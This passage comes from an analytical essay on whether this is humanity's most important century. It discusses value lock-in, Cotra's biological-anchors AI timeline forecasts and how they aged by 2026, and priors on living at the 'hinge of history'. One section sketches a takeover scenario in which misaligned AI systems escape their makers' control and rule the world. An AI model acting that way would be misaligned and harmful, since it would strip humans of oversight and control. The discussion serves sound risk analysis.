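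Finally, Karnofsky suggests that settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage on Earth until attackers found ways past them. MacAskill points out that once people had invented every important technology, no new weapons would appear to end the defenders' advantage. The groups that claimed star systems first could then keep them forever. They might claim them quickly, since he estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours. But nobody knows whether defenders would have the advantage in conflicts between star systems, and if attackers did, competition could continue.

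Any one of these would be enough to end military competition, but none would solve the earlier problem of stopping a society from changing its own values.

### Three long-run futures

Karnofsky divides the possible futures into three kinds:

- **Full discretionary lock-in:** governments choose what their societies will be like and keep them that way.
- **Predictable competitive dynamics:** competition never ends, and the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings come to fill most of the galaxy. They may do little except strive for resources.
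- **True dynamism:** the future stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people took steps to keep it that way.

He thinks Hanson's objection leads to the second of these futures, which would also be predictable in important ways. He argues that this century could be the most important even if the world stays dynamic. If all three futures are equally likely today and we end up with true dynamism, he would call establishing it the most important development of all time.

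Our century would decide that the world stays open if people now made sure that nobody could ever impose lock-in. If the world instead stayed open by luck, someone could still lock it in a thousand years later, and that later century would matter at least as much as ours. If lock-in is impossible, the world will stay open whatever anyone does, so our century would not have decided the outcome. Similarly, if endless competition always favours the same kind of beings, we might be able to predict the result but not change it.

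Keeping the future open may require some lock-in, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox". In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Karnofsky suggests that a virtual society could stop anyone from becoming a dictator, or protect basic human rights, by undoing changes. Hanson worries that any central power strong enough to limit competition would be dangerous, and guesses that it would make everyone's values converge much faster than competition would.

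### Why it might happen this century

Karnofsky argues that societies that reject lock-in will keep getting new chances to change their minds, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to achieve it. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% per century, there would be a 63% chance of it happening within 1,000 centuries. But the chance for this century would still be only 0.1%, so this is mainly an argument that lock-in will happen eventually. Karnofsky answers that digital people could fit a lot of history into a short time. At 1,000 times human speed, they would live through 10,000 years in a decade.

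Finnveden and colleagues give a more immediate reason. If AI made wars and revolutions happen much faster, human leaders might have to make society far more stable just to live out their natural lifespans. Once they had done that, extending the stability much further might take little extra effort.

MacAskill calls a similar process "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can hold power for ten years uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. It would need only 17 of these periods to last more than a million years, and 27 to last more than a billion. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each period, it would probably fall within a million years, but it would have a 17% chance of lasting that long and a surprisingly high 6% chance of lasting a billion.

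He also expects an intelligence explosion to make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. He thinks the result would probably be worse if a dictator took control than if an average person did, because people who seek that much power are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator also wouldn't have to listen to anyone who disagreed.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will, on average, remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the long-run future could be. A one-in-three chance that everything is settled by 2100, and otherwise nothing is, would give the same average, but he thinks partial narrowing is also possible. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. The estimate is a personal judgement, like Karnofsky's figure of at least 25%, and MacAskill doesn't show how he calculated it.

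### Permanence that nobody chose

This century's outcome could become permanent even if we fail to build AI that shares our goals. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people kept building ever more powerful AI without solving this problem, misaligned systems would probably end up ruling the world. The future could then depend on goals that nobody meant to give those systems.

After an AI takeover, humans might never regain control, but the AI systems' goals could still change. Systems that had escaped their makers' control might be unable to control their successors, and several systems with different goals might compete, as Hanson expects. A takeover would therefore make the hypothesis true in its first sense, that humans stop being the main force in the world, but in its second sense only if the AI systems' rule also became stable.

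Human extinction would be permanent for us, but it might mostly affect who lives in our part of the universe, rather than whether anyone does. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would someday settle this region. If we take both figures as 50%, the chance that the region stays empty is 25%.

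Humans could also lose control without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that the economy and other large social systems serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces both, people may lose their influence over these systems, along with their formal means of control. A government that no longer needed its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI or any system that intended harm.

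*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, both of which assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose their influence. But AI development relies on power grids, chip factories and working governments. If these began to fail, progress might slow and give people time to recover. There might be no such pause if AI systems could run them well without human help. Either way, a gradual loss of influence wouldn't lock in any particular set of values unless something also stopped the new system from changing.

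### If nothing can last

Without lock-in, the probability that the hypothesis is true in its second meaning falls from one in six, the figure implied by Karnofsky's estimates, to zero. The probability for the first meaning stays at one in three, because this century would still be humans' last chance to shape the move to a world run by something very unlike them. Karnofsky therefore considers lock-in a less important weak point than bottlenecks.

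But shaping that move would matter much less if the effects soon faded. If our influence halved every century, the total would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or two centuries of full influence, compared with ten million centuries for values that lasted a billion years. Two centuries of influence could still affect an enormous number of people, especially if digital people were easy to copy.

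## When transformative AI would arrive: the 2021 forecasts and how they aged

Lock-in, digital people and explosive growth can make this century special only if AI capable of producing them arrives before 2100. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he also said which other estimates he could sympathise with.

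| By | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could respect |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | more than 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 to 90% |

He began his estimates by considering how surprised he would be by different outcomes. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics, he would translate that into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% here because he thought such a claim carried some burden of proof.

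He relied most on Cotra's biological anchors, the method that compares the training of AI with brains and evolution.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford it. Her main approach has five steps:

1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second.
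2. Engineers may be worse designers than evolution, so the AI model should be about ten times as big, at 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
3. Bigger models need more examples to learn from. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows slightly more slowly than the number of parameters.
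4. An example costs more if the model has to work for a long time before anyone can tell how well it did.
5. The number of examples multiplied by the cost of each gives the total computation.

Cotra was least sure how long each training example would have to be. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, and it can write a whole essay by repeating this short task. But transformative AI might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution developed that ability over many generations, so training an AI to have it might require examples that last months or years. One year-long example would use about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly as much as the entire training of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

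She therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long tasks. She also tried three other comparisons. The lifetime anchor is the simplest. It counts what a brain does from birth to the age of about 32, or a billion seconds:

10<sup>15</sup> operations per second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Cotra multiplied the result by 1,000, from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, because machines learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. At her optimistic 2020 price of 10<sup>17</sup> operations per dollar, 10<sup>27</sup> operations would cost $10 billion. She then reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built such a system already, or at least made a fortune from something close to it. She therefore raised her median to about 10<sup>28</sup>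 and trusted the anchor less.

The evolution anchor is far larger. Cotra guessed that at any time since the first neurons appeared, about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive, each with the brainpower of a tiny worm, or 10,000 operations per second. Together they would have done 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or 10<sup>41</sup> operations in total. The genome anchor assumes a model that computes as much as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

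| Anchor | Median computation needed | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short tasks (about half a minute) | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium tasks (about nine hours) | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long tasks (about a year) | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

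The weights are Cotra's judgements. In the last case, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century at all.

### From a training run to a date

With the methods and prices of 2020, training on medium tasks would have cost about $300,000 trillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out the trends that Cotra expected to close the gap. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. After 2025, companies would double their spending on the largest training run every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country.

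If prices halve and algorithms become twice as efficient every two and a half years, the cost falls about a millionfold in 25 years. By 2045 the run on medium tasks would cost about $290 billion, close to 1% of American GDP today. A company that spent $300 million on its largest run in 2025 and doubled its spending every two years could afford it in 2045.

Cotra did this for all the anchors, with a range of values for each, and combined the results. The model gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

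### Other evidence from before 2021

Davidson had based a forecast only on how long people had been trying to build transformative AI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they hadn't succeeded, without considering brains. He estimated an 8% chance that it would arrive by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky took this mainly as a reason not to be shocked if it arrived soon, because the field is young and investment in it was growing quickly.

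Karnofsky also used a survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace emailed the world's leading AI scientists in 2016 and received 352 replies, as Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Karnofsky read the replies as implying about a 20% chance by 2036 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, which is very close to his own forecast. When Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022, the median date for a 50% chance had hardly moved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 survey put it 13 years earlier, at 2047.

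Those dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, the researchers did not expect an even chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2116, although this sounds like almost the same achievement. Karnofsky had already noticed such a gap in the earlier results and suspected that the researchers weren't thinking very hard about the question. He also doubted that the people who build AI are the right ones to forecast it, and compared relying on them to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

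Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, were much more sceptical. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters in a forecasting tournament. With the superforecasters' figures for prices and spending, her model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster put the chance at 3.75%. So most of the disagreement was about whether enough computation would produce transformative AI.

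*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* checked Karnofsky's probabilities against the reports he cited and found them reasonable. This confirms that he summarised the reports fairly, but if the reports shared a mistake, his probabilities would reflect it too.

### What critics said, and why Karnofsky partly agreed

Cotra modeled transformative AI as the product of a single enormous training run, carried out as soon as someone could pay for it. Critics objected that nobody would build AI this way, and Karnofsky agreed. He expected companies to start with narrow systems that earned money and collected data, gradually broaden them, and eventually combine enough of them to automate research.

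Karnofsky also agreed that computing power is probably not the only obstacle. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he pointed out that an AI has to practise a task an enormous number of times to learn it, which may be very hard to arrange for something like scientific research. A reader commenting on Cotra's 2022 revision, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, noted that her model leaves out regulation, which might delay AI by 20 years.

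Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method's comparison with brains and expected AI to arrive sooner than it forecast. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model's result mostly followed from its assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, because if they do, even a rerun of evolution eventually becomes affordable.

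Karnofsky replied that the method sets bounds on the date but doesn't pinpoint it. Cotra projected that by 2060 companies could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing. They would also have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles. He therefore found it hard to see how anyone could put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 below 25%.

The calculation works well as an argument against very late dates but is much weaker against early ones. If a brute-force method becomes affordable in 2045, a cleverer method might work in 2030, and the calculation can't show how likely that is. Karnofsky's upper limit of 50% on the probability of transformative AI by 2036 therefore rested mainly on his impression that every story about such early AI needed several uncertain things to go right.

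### Predicted and actual progress

Much of the method has held up. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that AI has improved since 2020 largely because companies used more computation, as Cotra expected. Spending and prices also changed roughly as she predicted. No new approach has replaced neural networks, although since 2024 models have improved partly by using more computation on each answer.

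Her big mistake was about algorithms. The table compares the long-run yearly growth rates she assumed with Epoch AI's measurements, which John Crox used in a 2025 review of Davidson's updated version of her model.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's assumption | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
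| Both together | 2.4 times | 10.7 times |

(Astral Codex Ten gives the expected total as 3.6 times, but Cotra's separate assumptions multiply to about 2.4.)

Over five years, growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies the total by about 80, while growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by about 140,000. The comparison in the first row is a little unfair to Cotra, because she expected spending to jump until 2025 and grow more slowly only after that. Companies also began training each model for longer, which she hadn't included. Neither point explains the error in her figure for algorithms.

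That figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought people would improve faster on a narrow test than they would in working toward transformative AI. Even without her adjustment, efficiency would have grown by a factor of only 1.7 a year. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by then matching a 2012 program was easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

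Although other errors made her dates too late, one had the opposite effect. She assumed that training data could grow more slowly than the number of parameters, but a 2022 result known as Chinchilla showed that the two should grow at the same rate. Correcting that error alone would have raised her estimate of the computation needed and given a later date.

The growth rates matter more than the strange choice of anchors. Needing ten times as much computation delays AI by about two and a half years at Cotra's rate, but by about one year at the measured rate. If AI has to learn from long tasks rather than medium ones, it needs about 3,000 times as much computation, which adds nine years at her rate but less than four at the measured one.

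GPT-3 took roughly 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train in 2020. If training compute then grew by a factor of 10.7 each year, it would reach the anchor for medium tasks in about 2031, instead of the mid-2040s. Crox got a similar answer, 2030, by putting the measured rates into Davidson's model. Both results assume that the growth continues for several more years, but spending can't keep rising this fast indefinitely.

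Marius Hobbhahn had already argued, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed and that her model was overconfident because it used single values for such uncertain trends. He thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra also moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, and gave a 35% chance that it would arrive by 2036. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year, the best AI models would complete about half of software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March she had decided this forecast was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

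### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, the research organisation where Cotra now works, measures AI by its "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the AI completes about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, though the uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly three and a half months. At that pace, 12 hours in February would become almost 90 by December. Cotra guessed over 100, but doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure it.

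METR's task lengths measure how much work a trained model can do, while Cotra's short, medium and long tasks are defined by how long a model must work in training before it gets feedback. A model that learned from short tasks might still complete long ones by doing many short steps in a row, so METR's results aren't good evidence about her anchors.

Planned Obsolescence raises the possibility that an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work could manage a project of any size. A month of programming is usually a collection of smaller jobs, so some copies could plan while others carry out the parts. Cotra doubts this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that need no knowledge of the whole might take two months. But if it works for most projects, AI may never need to train on year-long examples, which would make the anchors that assume more training compute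 irrelevant.

AI has also improved at deciding which experiments to run. In March 2026, Cotra thought AI systems were worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found evidence of a change in one field, AI research. It compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. The paper also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

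In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

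Today's models are a long way from PASTA. They come closest in mathematics and software, where a computer can check an answer quickly. The Riemann proof needed no laboratory, and a coding agent could run the experiments in *TasteVal*. Research in biology and engineering still has to wait for physical experiments. AI also struggles with long, messy jobs that have no clear right answer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes AI's difficulty running a business among the year's evidence.

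AI that automates AI research looks much closer than PASTA as a whole, but it hasn't fully arrived either. Early in 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, with no people needed, by the end of the year. By early December, people were still directing the work.

### Which way the 2021 numbers erred

Many forecasters now expect AI at this level within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved its dates slightly earlier again.

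The founders of Google DeepMind are similarly confident. Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*, from October 2026. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, from November. Neither forecast is about PASTA, and a system could think as well as a typical person without being able to speed up every science. Karnofsky's warning about asking AI companies to predict AI also applies to both men. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey were far more cautious, giving its rapid scenario for 2030 a 14% chance on average.

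None of Karnofsky's three dates has passed, so nobody can check his forecast against the outcome yet, and almost any outcome would be consistent with his estimate of "more than 10%" by 2036. But the evidence since 2021 suggests that his dates were too late. His upper limit on reasonable estimates has aged worst. In 2021 he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%, and many well-informed people now do. His lower limits on reasonable estimates still look much easier to defend.

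The error came partly from caution. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than her best measurement suggested. Karnofsky thought her report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, but he stayed close to its dates because he preferred to err on the conservative side. He also lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2060 because of the burden of proof. Each adjustment was reasonable, but they all made the forecast later.

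The mistake matters less to the claim about the century than one might expect, because 2030 and 2090 both fall within it. Given Karnofsky's other estimates, even certainty that AI will arrive by 2100 would raise the chance that this is the most important century for humanity only from a third to a half. The remaining uncertainty is about what happens after AI arrives, which better forecasts of the date can't resolve.

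## Whether it is too unlikely in advance that we live at the decisive time

Someone who accepts the forecasts about AI may still doubt that this century is the most important, because so few of the people who ever live can live at the decisive time. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues for this reason that Parfit's claim that we live at "the hinge of history" is quite unlikely. He first made the case in a blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), and much of the debate took place in its comments.

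### What MacAskill means by "influential"

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person could do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it for later. Investing includes financial investment and time spent persuading others to become altruists.

On this definition, an opportunity counts even if nobody takes it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they had kept quiet. Knowledge also matters, so a hunter-gatherer who had no way of knowing that their choices would shape the whole human future lived at a pivotal time but was not influential.

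Karnofsky's two meanings of "most important" depend more on what happens in a century than on what a donor can do about it. If humans lost control of the world and nobody could have prevented it, humans would still no longer be the main force in world events, but the century would not have been especially influential in MacAskill's sense.

He describes two worldviews that would make our time the hinge:

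- **The time of perils.** People have the technology to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to use it safely. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The danger has to fall later, because if it stays high, humanity probably has no long future to protect. People must also be able to reduce it.
- **Value lock-in.** Technology will soon make lock-in possible. MacAskill associates this view mainly with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who expected the goals of the first superintelligent AI, or of whoever controlled it, to determine the future.

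### One century in a million

Suppose civilization will last a million centuries and we could equally be in any of them. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that ours is the most influential is one in a million. Statisticians call this starting probability a prior, and update it as follows:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

To get from one in a million to even odds, we would need evidence a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill points out that a medical trial that barely reaches the usual standard of significance provides a factor of about three, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". The case for lock-in or a time of perils consists mostly of informal arguments, which few outsiders had examined closely when he wrote.

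In his later version, he counts people instead of centuries. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about as likely as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

A tiny prior isn't always a problem. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior of about one in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is "fishy" in the same way, because bad reasoning is another good explanation for why it seems true. People notice the events of their own time more than events of other times. Those who want the world to do more about extinction also have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

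Many earlier people could have made the same mistake. MacAskill mentions Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". In 2019 MacAskill guessed that at least one century in a hundred would have offered people strong-seeming evidence that they lived at the decisive time. Such evidence would then be at most 100 times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which would raise a prior probability of one in a million only to one in 10,000.

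### If the future might be short

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that this calculation assumes humanity will last. Parfit thought our time was decisive partly because humanity might not survive it. If we knew that a vast future was coming, we would not need to reduce the risk of extinction this century.

Mogensen suggests assuming only that the future is vast on average. It may then be tempting to divide one by the average number of centuries, but the correct prior is the average of one divided by the number. These can be very different. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million remain, counting ours. The average is about 900,000 centuries, which suggests a prior of one in 900,000. The correct figure is

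0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.1

or about one in ten. If ours is the last century, it is automatically the most influential of those that remain.

This reply defends the time-of-perils view well, but almost all of the 10% comes from futures in which humanity dies out. The chance that ours is the most influential century and that a million centuries follow is still about one in a million. Karnofsky's more ambitious meaning requires a civilization that lasts for billions of years, so Mogensen's correction doesn't help it much. Also, even if ours is the last century, it doesn't follow that anyone could have prevented the end.

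### Priors that favour early centuries

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, agrees that no ordinary evidence could overcome a prior of one in a million. But he rejects that prior, arguing that early centuries are more likely to be decisive, whoever lives in them. A single disaster could wipe out a small population on one planet, but not a civilization spread across distant stars. People may also invent technology that could destroy them before they invent technology that makes them safe.

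Toby Ord also points out, in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, that extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once, so an early one rules out all later ones. Suppose each century has a 1% chance of such an event if none has happened before. Then the event has a 1% chance of happening in the first century but only about a 0.37% chance of happening in the hundredth.

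To see how much this matters, suppose again that civilization lasts a million centuries, but make the chance that the *k*th century is decisive proportional to 1/*k*. Each tenfold stretch of history, such as centuries 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, then has about the same chance of containing the decisive one. Civilization is roughly 10,000 years old, so ours is about the 101st century. If none of the first 100 was decisive, the chance for ours is

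(1/101) / (1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/930

Ord prefers a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for events whose chance per period is constant but unknown. If something hasn't happened in *n* periods, Laplace's rule gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which makes the chance for this one about 1 in 2,000. But Ord would rather count lives than years. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which gives a chance of about 1 in 20. (A variant of the rule that he likes better halves both figures.)

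The table shows how much more likely the evidence would have to be if the claim is true than if it is false. The last column uses the one-in-six chance that Karnofsky's estimates imply for his more ambitious meaning.

| Prior | Chance for this century | Factor needed for even odds | Factor needed for one in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| All million centuries equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
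| Proportional to 1/*k* | 1 in 930 | 930 | 190 |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 19 | 4 |

MacAskill objects to Ord's approach partly because the answer depends on when one starts counting. Starting with civilization instead of with *Homo sapiens* raises the probability from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 100. He also objects that the rule gives odd results for other superlatives. Under it, the first person who ever lived would have to think they had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow.

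Ord replies that he would use the rule only when an early event can prevent later ones. The distinction is fair, because extinction prevents all later events, while a strong person doesn't stop a stronger one from being born. But it also means the two are estimating different things. Ord's rule gives the chance of an extinction or lock-in event, which could happen without anyone being able to influence it.

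He admits that his rule has another weakness. When applied to centuries, it gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that 2,000 of them would pass without the event. MacAskill thinks such a long wait should persuade us that the event is very unlikely in any given century.

Another commenter averaged over several simple patterns of how influence might change. Assuming a big future, they put the chance that the most decisive moment has already passed at over 50%, and the chance that it falls in the next ten centuries at 2%, or 0.2% per century. None of these priors is clearly right. Apart from Ord's count of lives, those that favour early centuries give this century a chance of roughly 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000, which is still low, though evidence could plausibly overcome it.

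Shlegeris also thinks MacAskill should doubt that we live so early in human history, rather than that early people have influence. If about a tenth of everyone born so far is alive today, living in the most decisive century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Someone who finds it too improbable that we live in the decisive century should find it nearly as hard to believe that we are so early, and should conclude that humanity's future is short or that we live in a simulation. This seems a strong reply, since anyone who expects a vast future already has to accept that we are extraordinarily early.

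### A visibly unusual century

In his essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky says the low prior is close to his biggest reason for hesitating in the past. A civilization that lasts for billions of years contains tens of millions of centuries, so he starts with a chance below one in 10 million that this century is the most important. He then raises it without a detailed argument about AI, because civilization is only about 10,000 years old and people have already built computers and begun exploring the solar system. The rest of his calculation resembles Garfinkel's. He uses a 10% chance that people will launch a stable galaxy-wide civilization within another 10,000 years, which averages 1 in 1,000 for each of those 100 centuries.

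He adds that today's economic growth can't last and that serious work on AI began only in the 1950s. He admits that 1 in 1,000 is still about 100 times lower than the 15–30% chance he gives the hypothesis, though the gap is actually 150 to 300 times.

MacAskill accepts much of this. He considers fast growth the best argument that our time is unusually influential. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, and such a period can last only about 10,000 years, then each century in it again has an average probability of 1 in 1,000. In 2019 he put his own probability, after allowing for such features, at 0.1% to 1%, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable". So he and Karnofsky hardly disagree before they consider the evidence about AI.

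Karnofsky's reply therefore works against a prior probability of one in a million, but MacAskill never used that figure as his final estimate. The reply also doesn't address MacAskill's further point that the next few centuries may be just as unusual. People in 2300 may also live on one planet in a fast-growing economy. Of Karnofsky's general signs that our time is unusual, only the recent start of AI research points to this century in particular.

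If the claim starts out unlikely, it takes strong evidence about AI to make it probable. If we start from 1 in 1,000 and use MacAskill's guess that the evidence is 100 times more likely if the claim is true, the probability rises to about 9%. If ten of the last 100 centuries would have had equally convincing evidence, this factor falls from 100 to ten and the probability is about 1%. The factor would have to be about 200 for the probability to reach one in six.

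That factor is easier to defend now than in 2019, because AI already does some of the research that people could then only speculate it would do. No earlier generation that thought it lived at the decisive time had machines that could prove famous theorems. But this is better evidence for the claim that transformative AI will arrive this century than for the claim that no later century will matter more.

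Karnofsky also distrusts this general style of argument. Someone may really live in the most important century, and a rule that always led people to deny it would fail when it mattered most. This shows that a low probability is a bad reason to ignore the possibility, but not that the prior is wrong, because the rule would still be right in nearly all other centuries. MacAskill agreed that even a 0.1% chance might justify spending significant resources on what would be best if the claim were true.

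Most of the million centuries are also irrelevant to someone deciding what to do, because nobody can send money to the past and few could hope to preserve a fund for more than about 1,000 years. If only ten centuries are in reach, treating them all alike gives ours a one-in-ten chance of being the most influential, and evidence favoring it by a factor of nine would raise that to even odds. MacAskill still finds it unlikely that ours is the most influential of the centuries in reach. He thinks showing that we are more influential than people in the next few centuries is much harder than showing that the next thousand years matter more than those that follow.

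### Has influence been growing?

MacAskill's other argument doesn't depend on a prior. He thinks people's influence has grown over time, mainly because their knowledge has grown, and expects this to continue. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They couldn't have deflected an asteroid, had no idea how long humanity might last, and probably approved of torturing heretics. We would rather they had passed their money on to us than tried to improve the far future themselves.

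The same is partly true of people in 1970, who had not yet heard of nuclear winter. If knowledge keeps growing, people a few centuries from now may wish we had left them our money.

Mogensen finds it surprising that later people could have more influence than earlier people, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. He thinks MacAskill gets this result by counting much of what earlier people could achieve through later ones as investment. The line between investment and direct spending is unclear. Persuading people to become altruists counts as investment, but MacAskill suggests that shaping values through religious institutions might have been a direct opportunity in 1600. If investment means any spending whose benefits come much later, everything longtermists do to improve the far future is investment.

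Mogensen's more practical objection is that MacAskill compares direct spending today with direct spending in the past, whereas a donor must choose between spending and investing now. Suppose a coin spent directly in 1600 did one unit of good, and investing it would have done the same. Today each option does 100 units. Influence has grown a hundredfold, but that growth is no reason to prefer investing.

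Crowding may also counteract the gains from growing knowledge. One commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the people who found a field such as AI safety can achieve far more per person than those who later enlarge it by 1%. Eradicating smallpox was likewise a much better opportunity than most of today's global health work.

The trend would also stop with extinction or lock-in. Wiser people in 2500 will have little influence if an AI system has already settled how the world is run. Shlegeris, writing in 2020, expected the year someone builds the first superintelligence to be more decisive than his own. That fits MacAskill's rising trend, but the peak could still come before 2100. The inductive argument is therefore better evidence that the present year isn't the most important than that the present century isn't.

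### Whether an earlier century could rank higher

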